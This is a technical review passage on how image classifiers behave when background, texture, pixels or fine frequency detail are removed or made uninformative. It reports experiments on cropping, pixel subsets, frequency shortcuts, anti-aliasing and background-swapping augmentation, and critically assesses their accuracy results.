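Cropping removes part of the background without leaving a hole or a pasted edge, so the image still looks like an ordinary photograph. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested six networks, from AlexNet to CLIP, on many framings of each image with different positions and zoom levels. They found that a suitable framing could produce the correct answer for 98.91% of ImageNet images.

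This is an upper limit, because choosing the framing that works requires knowing the answer. Trying many framings also gives a network many chances to be right. If each of ten new framings independently had a 10% chance of correcting an error, at least one would succeed 65% of the time, even if none showed the object especially well.

However, the researchers also developed a method that makes a network zoom in before predicting, and this raised accuracy without access to the label. This is better evidence that networks benefit from a narrower view. Part of the benefit may come from magnification, because a network's input size is fixed and the object takes up more of those pixels after cropping. Cropping can therefore remove information about the surroundings and add detail about the object.

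### Recognition from 5% of the pixels

Networks can also give the right answer when almost all of the image is removed. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of pixels that kept a network confident in its answer. They used the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

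The search starts with all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The program masks each pixel in turn with the average colour and measures the network's confidence in its original answer. It permanently masks the pixel that matters least, then repeats the process with the rest. Masking a whole image this way takes about 525,000 trials. The pixels masked last form the subset. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep the network at least 99% confident.

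The researchers then kept 5% of the pixels in every image, about 51, and compared these chosen pixels with random ones. The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
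| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who saw only the chosen pixels of 100 test images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who saw complete images. The four did better when more pixels were visible. The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the complete images.

The random pixels are a second example of how unfamiliar images affect a network. A network trained on complete images did no better than chance on them, but another network trained on such images reached 51.3%. The first network's failure therefore does not show that the pixels lacked useful information.

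The result for the chosen pixels is harder to interpret. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain real patterns in the dataset, because networks trained on them also classify new examples accurately. But the program chose the pixels using a network that was given the complete image, even for the test images, so the choice of pixels can reveal that network's prediction. In an extreme case, a program could keep pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, and their positions alone would identify the class. The 95% accuracy therefore does not show that 51 pixels would be enough if they were chosen without using the rest of the image. The 51.3% accuracy for random pixels does not have this problem, because their selection does not depend on the image.

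Each network could classify images from a few pixels, but the subsets were specific to the network that produced them. Another ResNet of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Networks of two other designs reached 27.5% and 29.2%.

For ImageNet, the researchers used a faster search that estimates the importance of all pixels at once and removes many at a time. The network Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels on average to remain at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels were outside the object, such as the plate and table around a pizza or the bamboo near a giant panda.

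The chosen pixels were often near the edges of the image, which Carter and colleagues took as evidence that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. But the faster search also mostly chose pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search had found different subsets, so part of the pattern may come from the search method. A subset also shows only which pixels are enough for an answer. A network that can recognise a panda from bamboo may recognise it equally well from its face.

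On CIFAR-10, the networks needed fewer pixels for their wrong answers than for their right ones, even though they were less confident when wrong. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased both accuracy and the number of pixels needed.

Removing pixels at random had a similar effect on subset size. Carter and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the pixels from every image during both training and testing. This lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the network, but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on images with added noise, blur and other damage. The researchers suggest that random deletion breaks up the sparse patterns the networks would otherwise rely on.

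## Filtering out fine detail

A filter removes one level of detail across the whole image, such as the finest texture or the broadest shading, whereas deleting pixels leaves holes. Removing fine detail from images usually lowers a network's accuracy, but blurring the signals inside the network at the right places raises accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Low and high frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has a direction, a strength, a position and a frequency, which is the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. For example, a row of pixels with the values 110, 90, 110, 90 and so on is the sum of two patterns. One is a constant 100, which has a frequency of zero. The other alternates between +10 and −10 from one pixel to the next, at the highest frequency a row of pixels can have.

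Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split images in four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel. A 32-by-32-pixel image gives a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, one for each pattern, with frequency zero at the centre and higher frequencies further out.
2. Draw a circle of radius *r* around the centre.
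3. Set every number outside the circle to zero and reverse the transform. The result is the low-frequency image.
4. Go back to the full grid, set every number inside the circle to zero and reverse the transform. The result is the high-frequency image.

Adding the two images restores the original. For a CIFAR-10 picture and *r* = 12, the low-frequency image keeps about 43% of the patterns and looks almost the same as the original. The high-frequency image keeps only stripes less than 2.7 pixels apart, so it has no broad areas of light and dark, and people can barely make anything out in it. With *r* = 4, the low-frequency image keeps about 5% of the patterns and is very blurry.

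Ordinary blurring also weakens high frequencies, but gradually. A sharp cut-off at a circle in the frequency domain leaves faint ripples next to edges, so even a low-frequency image that looks normal to people may be unlike the images a network was trained on.

### Right answers from a meaningless image

Haohan Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and presented eight test images that they had split into low-frequency and high-frequency images at *r* = 12. The network classified the originals and the high-frequency images correctly, but it misclassified the low-frequency images, which people would recognise easily. Its answers for these eight images therefore depended mainly on detail that people hardly notice.

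The researchers chose the eight images to illustrate the effect, so the images do not show how common it is. A test on object detection, in which a network must locate objects as well as name them, suggests that low frequencies matter more on average. The network scored 35.6% on the original photographs, 27.5% on low-frequency versions and 10.7% on high-frequency versions. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, it recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, and the researchers could not see why.

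### Which frequencies a network learns first

To find out when a network learns to use low and high frequencies, Haohan Wang and colleagues tested one at intervals during training on low-frequency versions of its training images. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the *r* = 4 versions correctly. It learned to use the higher frequencies later.

They then shuffled the labels, so that the pictures had no connection to their classes and the network could only memorise them. The network needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked on the *r* = 4 images. They concluded that a network has no built-in preference for low frequencies when it memorises, and that with correct labels it learns them first because they are the better guide to the class.

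This explanation was tested by training networks on only one part of each image and evaluating them on complete images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the network trained on complete images scored 85.6%.

| Radius *r* | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks in the right-hand column were trained on images without the broad areas of light and dark that dominate a complete image. The test images therefore differed much more from their training images than from those of the low-frequency networks, so their results do not show that high frequencies contain no useful information.

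The order in which a network learns frequencies depends on which ones best separate the classes, so it does not always learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four artificial datasets with four classes each. In each dataset, one class used only a single band of frequencies, which was the lowest band in the first dataset and the highest in the last. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four. On photographs, it quickly learned zebras, whose pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds, whose pictures are weak at almost every frequency.

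### The claimed trade-off with robustness

Haohan Wang and colleagues also argue that using high frequencies makes a network more accurate but less robust. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly but gives a different answer for its low-frequency version. An attacker who can change the image by more than the distance between the two can substitute the low-frequency version. The network therefore cannot be both accurate on this image and robust to changes of that size.

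The proof is valid, but it covers only individual images and changes large enough to remove all the high frequencies, so it does not show that a network must lose overall accuracy to become more robust.

Researchers smoothed the kernels in a trained network's first layer by adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours, which makes the network less sensitive to high frequencies. The strongest smoothing lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.6% to 63.1% and raised accuracy on images with small adversarial perturbations only from 0.3% to 8.6%. Sensitivity to fine detail may therefore explain only a small part of the network's vulnerability, although smoothing also disrupts the later layers, which were trained with the original kernels.

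### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. The term "shortcut" is broader here than elsewhere, because it includes frequencies that may still work when conditions change.

To find them, Shunxin Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the test images of a class and measured how much the loss increased. They ranked the frequencies by this increase and selected the top 5%. They then filtered every test image, including those of other classes, to keep only these frequencies. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes.

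| Class | Recognised in original images | Recognised after filtering | Other classes' images given this label after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |

The researchers identify a shortcut when the values in the last two columns are both high, as they are for zebras and container ships. The zebra shortcut seems to be stripes, since the network also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with more than 99% confidence.

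Training on stylised images did not prevent shortcuts. Recognition of filtered zebras fell to 6%, but recognition of filtered Siamese cats rose to 98%, apparently because the network relied on a simple shape. With the same filter, the network labelled 55% of the other images "Siamese cat", so part of the 98% is due to a bias toward that label.

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and misses those that are useful only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) uses a six-stage search instead. The first stage divides the grid of frequencies into large squares and tries many random selections of 60% of them. For each class, the program keeps the selections that give the lowest loss, divides them into smaller squares and repeats the process. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain. The search took 220 hours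 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for testing each frequency separately.

In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete "window screen" images, but 94% after a filter removed about 95% of their frequencies. However, the researchers chose the filter for that class, so using it on a new image would require already knowing the image's class. Their criterion for a shortcut also no longer counts images of other classes, even though the filter may leave a mesh-like pattern that makes many of them resemble a window screen.

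### Shifted tests that still contain the shortcut

Testing a network on new styles of image exposes a shortcut only if the new styles remove it. Shunxin Wang and colleagues showed this with paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of ten classes related to the training classes. They counted "zebra" as correct for a horse and "container ship" as correct for a fishing vessel. The ResNet-18 was right for 37% of the images overall. It scored 3% on horses, which have a zebra's shape without the stripes, but 43% on fishing vessels, whose textures resemble those of container ships. A test with only the vessels would have made the network look better at handling new styles than it was. The horse result is weaker evidence, since "zebra" is actually the wrong label for a horse.

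Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found a similar pattern with established tests. Networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, or on photographs with added noise, blur or fog. Both tests keep most of the original texture. The advantage largely disappeared on sketches and reversed on a collection of cartoons, paintings and toys. Some of the advantage on photographs may exist just because classes with distinctive textures are easier to classify.

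A network that used frequency shortcuts could still learn other cues. Of the four networks tested, a compact transformer called CCT had the most frequency shortcuts, yet it scored 57.7% on the damaged photographs, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Blurring before downsampling

The clearest gain from removing detail comes from blurring inside the network. Convolutional networks shrink their internal maps in stages, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. This downsampling can cause aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the smaller grid turns into a false, coarser one.

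*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group. If the input is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, taking the larger value of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the same pattern by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1.

The remedy is to calculate the maximum at every position, blur these maxima and only then discard every second value. With a blur that weights each value and its two neighbours 1:2:1, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. The same method works for other kinds of downsampling.

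Zhang expected the blur to make networks less sensitive to small shifts, and it did. With the strongest blur, a ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an image the same label in 91.3% of cases, up from 89.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose unexpectedly for all nine networks with each of the three blurs tested. The ResNet-50 improved from 76.2% to 77.0%, which is almost three quarters of the gain from doubling its number of layers. The largest improvement was 1.95 percentage points, for a ResNet-18.

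If blurring before downsampling improves accuracy, that does not contradict the rule that extra information cannot hurt an ideal classifier. Downsampling by two in each direction discards three quarters of the values with or without the blur. With the blur, each remaining value also depends on its discarded neighbours, so blurring does not necessarily reduce the amount of useful information that reaches the next layer.

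Blurring may help partly because it lets a network learn about shifts from fewer examples. When Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the images, blurring raised accuracy from 91.6% to as much as 93.2%. When training included shifted copies, blurring slightly lowered accuracy on shifted test images, from 93.8% to between 93.2% and 93.7%.

In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos et al. (2021) showed that the location of the blur matters. They added blurs of different strengths to a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

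| Location of the added blur | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5% |
| Extra connections that downsample | 76.6% to 77.2% |
| First layer | 74.6% to 76.2% |
| All convolutional layers | 61.5% to 74.2% |
| Selected downsampling layers together | 77.5% |

Adding a blur helps the connections that skip blocks of layers, because their kernels cover only one position and so cannot learn to blur. The first layer's kernels are seven positions wide and can learn a suitable blur themselves, so adding another only removes detail. Blurring every layer removes detail that would not have caused aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also advise against blurring the input image, because that would discard detail before the network could use it, and later layers would create new high frequencies anyway.

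The network with selective blurring beat the standard one whichever one of 16 frequency bands was removed from the test images, so its advantage did not come from ignoring fine detail in the photograph. The gain shrank to 0.4 percentage points with longer training, but rose to 1.1 points when both networks also trained on randomly altered images.

Later methods are designed to lose less detail. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposes a blur that adapts to the content at each position. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a way of downsampling that handles shifts without blur, though adding a slight blur still improved accuracy. *Deep Nets with Subsampling Layers Unwittingly Discard Useful Activations at Test-Time* (2024) recovers some of the values that downsampling discards, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of networks that already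 had Zhang's blur.

### Blurring the images themselves

Training on blurred images usually makes a network worse at classifying sharp ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Haohan Wang and colleagues, training on low-frequency images lowered accuracy on complete images by 8 to 24 percentage points. Some of this loss comes from the mismatch between training and test images. Likewise, *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports that networks trained on sharp images became unreliable on blurred ones, and that brief extra training on blurred images fixed much of the problem.

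Training a network on blurred images before adding sharp ones, which resembles how infants' vision develops, can reduce its accuracy. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), a network trained on blurred images for 250 passes, and then on a mixture of blurred and sharp ones for 500, was less accurate than one trained only on the mixture for 500 passes.

Blurring only the test images can instead lower accuracy, because it removes detail that the trained model uses. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the images shown to a large CLIP model that had already been trained. Its average accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or stylised images fell from 78% to 72%, which was also the human average. The model also behaved more like people. Its shape bias rose from 60% to the human level of 96%, and its errors were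 more often on images that people also got wrong. The people had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and human vision loses much of the fine detail in that time.

### When fine detail is noise

Whether a frequency helps or hurts accuracy depends on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026), removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10% on tasks that depend on texture, such as recognising fabrics or types of ground. On images of bowel tissue, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. For fabrics, the best filter removed only the 17 lowest of 447 frequency levels. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was 0.6 percentage points.

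Şirin and colleagues suggest that the lowest frequencies mostly contain shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but predict the class less well than finer patterns. Similarly, in the simplicity-bias experiments of Shah and colleagues, networks became more accurate on new examples from the same source once an easy but noisy cue was removed. Şirin and colleagues saw this improvement with real images.

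Finer patterns were more informative, but removing the high frequencies from the texture images hardly changed accuracy because the networks had been relying on the lowest frequencies. A cue that seems unimportant when researchers remove it may therefore be one that the network has not learned to use.

The benefit also depended on the network's earlier training. On the ground images, removing low frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by at most 1.5%, did not help the larger DINOv3 and sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of these models, so the models could not adapt to the filtered images as a network trained from scratch could.

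Fine detail is useful when it has the same relation to the class in training and testing, as on the standard CIFAR-10 test. It acts as noise when downsampling turns it into false patterns, or when the new images have different textures, as drawings do. A blur just before downsampling can remove the detail that would become false patterns, and the rest of the network can still use fine detail. Removing fine detail to handle drawings can improve accuracy on them but reduce it on ordinary photographs, where the detail would still help.

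## Retraining with backgrounds and textures made uninformative

The most direct way to test whether less input can improve accuracy is to train a new network on images in which a cue has been made useless, then evaluate it on the ordinary test set. The test photographs are unedited and keep every cue, so odd-looking edits can't distort the score. If the new network beats one with standard training, learning without the cue helped even on images where the cue is still useful.

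Such a gain can also occur because editing usually makes the training images more varied, which reduces overfitting whether or not the cue did any harm. Accuracy can also fall even if the cue was not useful, because a network trained only on edited images may do worse on ordinary photographs, which differ from its training images.

### Stylised training images

Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps the large shapes but replaces surface textures with brushwork unrelated to the class. When they trained and tested a BagNet with 9×9-pixel patches on the stylised images, its top-5 accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, so small patches now contained little information about the class.

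They then trained a ResNet-50 in four ways and tested each version on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 92.86% |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 82.62% |
| Both | 74.59% | 92.14% |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.72% | 93.28% |

Only the last version beat standard training, by 0.59 percentage points, or about 295 validation images. This is weak evidence that ignoring texture helps on ordinary photographs, because the network finished training on photographs in which texture predicted the class, and its first training set was twice as large as the standard one.

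The network trained only on stylised images, whose textures were uninformative, lost 16 points of accuracy, although its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The unfamiliarity of ordinary photographs probably explains little of this loss, because the network's top-5 accuracy was higher on them (82.6%) than on new stylised images (79.0%).

The benefits were larger on other tasks. The version in the last row was a better starting point for a network that locates objects, raising the detection score on one standard dataset from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on stylised images was also more accurate than the standard one under most kinds of distortion, such as noise and altered contrast, but less accurate on blurred images.

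### Shape or variety?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the network's use of shape, but it could also come from the variety that stylisation adds to the training images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested these two explanations against each other in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes.

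One study used several sets of special training images, including edge maps, which keep the outlines of a photograph but not its texture, and edge maps repainted in the style of paintings. Each network trained first on one special set and then on that set together with ordinary photographs. All the networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary test images, but their results differed on cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of distortion.

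| Special training images | Answers matching the shape, out of 100 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network classify by shape more often than training on stylised photographs did, but it slightly lowered accuracy on distorted images. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy on distorted images, though the network's preference for shape was fairly low. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that training on varied styles makes a network robust and that a stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

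The comparison is not perfectly even because, in the second stage of training, both kinds of edge map had only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs in the loss, while stylised photographs had full weight. But plain and stylised edge maps had the same low weight, and adding style to the edge maps still raised accuracy on distorted images by almost 10 points.

The standard network also seems to have learned useful patterns that it didn't normally use. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its kernels fixed, and used blurred images to adjust only the settings that rescale its internal signals. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%.

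How much a network loses by relying less on texture depends on the task. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard ImageNet network with one whose kernels cover a wider area, which encourages it to use shape. They retrained only the last layer for each task. The wider kernels raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Breeds are harder to tell apart for a network that makes less use of fur patterns. Texture may not be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy on a dataset of pure textures hardly changed.

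### Random backgrounds on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues used the same approach for backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes, so that the background no longer indicated the object's class. They also trained networks on the dataset's other versions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the background from that of pasting.

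| Backgrounds in training | Original test images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Same class, pasted | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Random class, pasted | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Next class, pasted | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy over normal training by 18.0 points on random test backgrounds (17.3 in the paper's text) and by 22.3 points on test backgrounds always taken from the next class on the list. The network had largely learned to ignore backgrounds, since it scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, little better than guessing.

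On the original images, the same network lost 12.7 points. Most of this loss came from the pasting, since a network trained on pasted backgrounds from the right class, which were still informative, lost 10.9 points. Making the backgrounds uninformative lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points on the original images and by 3.1 points on pasted images with same-class backgrounds, but raised it by 20 points on images with random backgrounds.

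The bottom row of the table shows that a misleading background can still be informative. If every object appears on a background from the next class, the background still reveals the class, but through a different rule. The network learned that rule and did badly when the rule no longer applied.

### How ForAug recombines objects and backgrounds

Rough cut-outs were a major handicap on ImageNet-9. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, used newer image-editing tools and applied the idea to all of ImageNet. Their method has four steps:

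1. A program outlines the object, guided by the name of its class and of a broader category. For a sorrel, for example, the broader category is "horse". It can suggest up to three outlines.
2. A second program erases the object and fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. Six trained classifiers judge the result. The best outline gives an object they recognise against grey and a background in which they no longer detect the class. The score also discourages very large outlines, and the method discards backgrounds that are at least 80% filled in.
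4. During training, the method pairs each object with a background, changes the object's size, places it at a random position and softens its edges.

The first three steps happen once, but the fourth produces new combinations in every pass through the data. Some training images remain ordinary photographs, and their share grows as training goes on. The usual augmentation, such as cropping and colour changes, comes afterwards.

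The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaged over three training runs. ViT-B and ViT-L are medium and large vision transformers. DeiT-B and DeiT-L are the same designs trained with much stronger augmentation.

| Network | Other augmentation | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Basic | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B | Moderate | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| DeiT-B | Strong | 81.9% | 81.9% |
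| DeiT-L | Strong | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Moderate | 78.3% | 78.8% |

The largest gain, 6.0 points, came with the weakest augmentation. In that setting, larger transformers were less accurate than smaller ones, which suggests that they were overfitting and would have benefited from almost any added variety. With strong augmentation, the medium-sized transformer reached 81.9% without ForAug and did not improve with it. ForAug did help the large transformer, although its baseline accuracy varied widely from run to run.

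### Where ForAug's gain comes from

ForAug breaks the link between background and class, and also changes the position, size and scene of each object. Nauen and colleagues tested different choices of background using a small transformer, ViT-S, on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They repeated part of the comparison on ImageNet.

| Background in recombined images | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
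|---|---|---|
| No recombination | 68.3% | 79.1% |
| The object's own background, filled in | 69.9% | – |
| A background from the same class | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| A background from any class | 77.5% | 81.4% |

On TinyImageNet, moving and resizing objects within their own backgrounds raised accuracy by 1.6 points, and swapping backgrounds within a class added another 5.6. The swaps prevented the network from memorising particular combinations of object and scene. They could not have broken the link between background and class, because every cow still stood in a scene from a cow photograph.

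Only the last step, using backgrounds from any class, made the background uninformative. It added 2.0 of the 9.2 points gained on TinyImageNet and 0.7 of the 2.3 gained on ImageNet. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of uninformative backgrounds, since this step also places each object in many more scenes. With an even smaller transformer, the step added almost nothing. Most of ForAug's gain on ordinary photographs therefore seems to come from more varied training images.

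On ImageNet, too, recombined images helped only when ordinary photographs were mixed in. In one comparison, ViT-S scored 68.7% when trained only on recombined images, about 10 points below standard training, and 81.2% when ordinary photographs were added. On TinyImageNet, recombined images alone beat standard training by 4.6 points, perhaps because a network overfits more on a smaller dataset. But gradually increasing the share of ordinary photographs worked better there too, while gradually decreasing it gave little benefit.

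The method also depends on erasing the original object from each background. When Nauen and colleagues pasted objects onto complete photographs, accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 68.7% on filled-in backgrounds. Pasting a dog onto a photograph of a bus leaves two objects in the picture, and the label could refer to either.

Breaking the link between objects and backgrounds helps more on test images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photos. DeiT-B gained nothing on ordinary ImageNet. Its accuracy did rise, from 59.1% to 62.8%, when objects half as wide as the picture were pasted onto random backgrounds. The gain was smaller on the objects' own backgrounds, from 74.1% to 75.4%. The network therefore got better at handling backgrounds without scoring higher on the ordinary test.

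### Random masking

Some common augmentations hide part of each training image. Cutout covers a random square, and random erasing covers a random rectangle. The position changes on each pass through the training data, so neither method removes any cue permanently. If a mask hides a given pixel in a quarter of the passes, the chance that it hides that pixel ten times in a row is about one in a million.

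Random masking can discourage a network from depending on one small detail, such as a dog's nose, but it does not change how well the background predicts the class. If nine in ten cows stand on grass, a mask over the cow may leave grass as the best remaining clue.

Adding ForAug's background changes raised ViT-B's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8% even when the training recipe already included random erasing and a random series of other alterations. The benefit disappeared only when the recipe also used MixUp, which blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another.

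These stronger methods can make a shortcut worse. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matched the bird. Adding MixUp, CutMix and colour changes lowered overall test accuracy from 68.4% to 61.5%, and worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the additions made the network rely more on backgrounds. They applied all three at once, so it is unclear which one was responsible.

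### Images that improve during training

A researcher can also withhold information only at the start of training and restore it later. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) models this on the development of human eyesight from birth to age 25. Early training images are blurred, nearly colourless and stripped of faint patterns. A program removes these patterns by deleting every frequency in the image's Fourier transform whose strength is below a threshold. As training progresses, the blur and the threshold decrease and the colours return.

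Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The version tuned for accuracy scored 65.0% on ordinary test images and had a shape bias of 70%, compared with 63.0% and 34% for standard training. A balanced version had a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape had a shape bias of 90%.

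The versions differ partly in how long the restrictions last. Training takes 300 passes through the data, and the accuracy version reaches the simulated age of 25 after 75 passes, the balanced version after 150 and the shape version only at the end. The most accurate network therefore spent most of its training on full-quality images. On a smaller dataset of 280,000 images, even the accuracy version only matched standard training, so the evidence for a gain on ordinary images is limited.

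Removing faint patterns mattered more for shape bias than blurring did. With the balanced settings, shape bias was 41% with blurring alone, 73% with faint patterns removed alone, and 85% with all three restrictions together. When Lu and colleagues trained the network on the same stages in random order, it ended with a lower shape bias, so the order matters for shape bias. This control doesn't show whether the order also explains the 2-point gain in accuracy.

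The balanced network was much more accurate than the standard network on damaged photographs, and about twice as accurate under the most severe noise, blur and weather effects. Its training included blurry images, which probably explains some of its advantage on blur, but the training did not include rain or snow.

Another test used scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, such as a cat made of clouds. The standard network recognised 8.7% of the shapes, a network trained on stylised images 14.3% and the shape version 36.2%. As with the visual anagrams, stylised training improved whole-shape recognition much less than that network's high shape bias suggests.

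### Swapping backgrounds when the shortcut always works

Many methods for correcting shortcuts give extra weight to training images in which the shortcut fails, so they cannot work without such images. On Waterbirds, for example, a method that retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% when the training set included some mismatched backgrounds, but 15.1% when it included none.

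Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations of foreground and background. For Waterbirds, people labeled 287 photographs by marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird. A small network learned from these labels to find the birds in the remaining images. A second network filled in the backgrounds, and the program resized, moved and rotated the birds before pasting them onto new backgrounds.

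When all the original training backgrounds matched the birds, this raised overall accuracy from 68.4% to 95.1% and worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2%. When some of the original backgrounds were already mismatched, overall accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 95.0%. All of these gains were measured on a distribution-shifted test set.

The quality of the filled-in scenery made little difference. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Outlines that were too small did much more damage, since parts of the bird remained in the background, while outlines that were too large did little harm. Nauen and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered ForAug's outlines.

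On a dataset of dogs in different landscapes, AutoBackSwap was usually the best of the methods trained on that dataset. But in the hardest setting, CLIP was 92.8% accurate without any training on the dataset, while AutoBackSwap was 85.7% accurate. Very broad training can therefore protect against a shortcut specific to one dataset, although it did not on Waterbirds, where CLIP scored 60.0%.

### Ordinary and shifted accuracy compared

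The table compares each change with standard training of the same network. A dash marks a test without a comparable figure. Random pixel deletion comes from Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which deleted pixels from the test images as well.

| Change to training | Data and network | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images only | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 60.2% | Higher on most distortions, lower on blur |
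| Stylised and ordinary, then ordinary | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 76.7% | – |
| Stylised, then stylised and ordinary | 20 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | About 87% for both | Distortions: 64.7% → 77.6% |
| Edge maps, then edge maps and ordinary | 20 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | About 87% for both | Distortions: 64.7% → 62.0% |
| Random backgrounds only | ImageNet-9, ResNet-50 | 86.0% → 73.2% | Random backgrounds: 53.6% → 71.5% |
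| ForAug | ImageNet, ViT-B, moderate augmentation | 77.6% → 81.1% | Drawings and other renditions: 38.4% → 48.7% |
| ForAug | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.3% → 78.8% | Renditions: 40.5% → 43.7% |
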